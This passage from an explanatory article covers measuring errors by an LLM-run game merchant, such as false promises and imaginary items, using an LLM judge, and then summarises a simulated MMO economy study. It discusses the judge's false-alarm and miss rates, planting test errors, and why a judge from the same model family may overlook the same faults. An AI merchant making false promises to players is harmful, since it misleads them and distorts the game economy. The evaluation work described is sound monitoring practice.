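With these figures, the formula gives (4.5% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%), or about 1.9%. But the result is sensitive to the estimated false-alarm rate. If the developer had estimated it at 4% instead of 3%, the result would have been 0.7%. When errors are this rare, it is safer for a person to read all 45 flagged conversations.

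Missed errors are harder to find. Only four of the 955 unflagged conversations contain one, so a random sample of 100 would probably include none. The developer can better estimate how often the judge misses errors by inserting 50 false promises into other transcripts and counting how many it catches, provided the inserted promises are as subtle as the real ones.

A judge that reads only the conversation can't tell that the cloak is imaginary, so it should also receive the stock list, the permitted gifts and the function calls. The judge should preferably come from a different company than the merchant's model, since related models may overlook the same faults. Maiorano lists the use of Gemini models for the assistant, the users and the judge as a weakness of the framework.

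### From one shop to an economy

Tests of single conversations can measure how often a merchant undercharges, but not what happens to prices when thousands of players notice. In *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated a small game economy with language models as the players. The agents could gather resources, improve their characters, buy from a shop, trade at auction, bargain in private chat or spend real money on tokens, the game's currency.

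To make the agents resemble real players, the researchers took a week of records from 16,294 players of an online game by NetEase and grouped similar players. GPT-4 then described each group, such as casual players who spend little time or money. The main simulation used GPT-3.5 to run 30 agents with these profiles for 200 steps.

Crafting material sold for an average of 6.86 tokens at auction and 6.46 in direct trades. The auction price tended to rise when buyers outnumbered sellers, with a correlation of 0.67. Across scarce, moderate and rich worlds, more plentiful resources made players more equal but less inclined to spend real money. These results fit economic theory, but Xu and colleagues did not compare the simulated prices with those in the original game.

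GPT-4 also rated how well the agents' decisions matched their profiles, with average scores of 3.75 to 3.89 out of 5. Three people rated a fifth of the sample and agreed with GPT-4 95% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence if most scores were 4, because raters would then often agree by chance.

The simulation could not show how a merchant's small errors affect prices, because its merchant followed fixed rules and made none. When agents attempted actions that the game didn't allow, such as bidding tokens they didn't have, software rejected the actions before they could affect the market.

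A studio could adapt the method by running the same economy with each of three versions of a shop. One would always charge correctly, another would make errors at random at the rate measured in conversation tests, and the third would make the same error whenever it received the same request. The studio would need to run each version many times, because prices also vary by chance, and then compare the average prices and the number of tokens in circulation.

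The shop with repeatable errors is the most interesting case because players can learn to exploit them. The loss then depends on how quickly the news spreads, whereas the loss from random errors is roughly their number multiplied by their average cost. Xu and colleagues' agents remember profitable actions and can message everyone, so they might discover a repeatable error and pass it on.

The direction of the effect isn't obvious either. If the shop gives away crafting material, the material's price should fall, but the tokens that players save can raise the price of everything else.

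Thirty agents are too few to study rare errors. Over 200 steps they make about 6,000 decisions. If one decision in ten is a purchase from the shop and 1% of purchases go wrong, the simulation will contain about six errors, too few to distinguish their effect from the auction's normal fluctuations. A studio could use language models to find out how players react to a faulty shop, then copy those reactions into simple rule-based players, which need so little computing power that thousands can be simulated.
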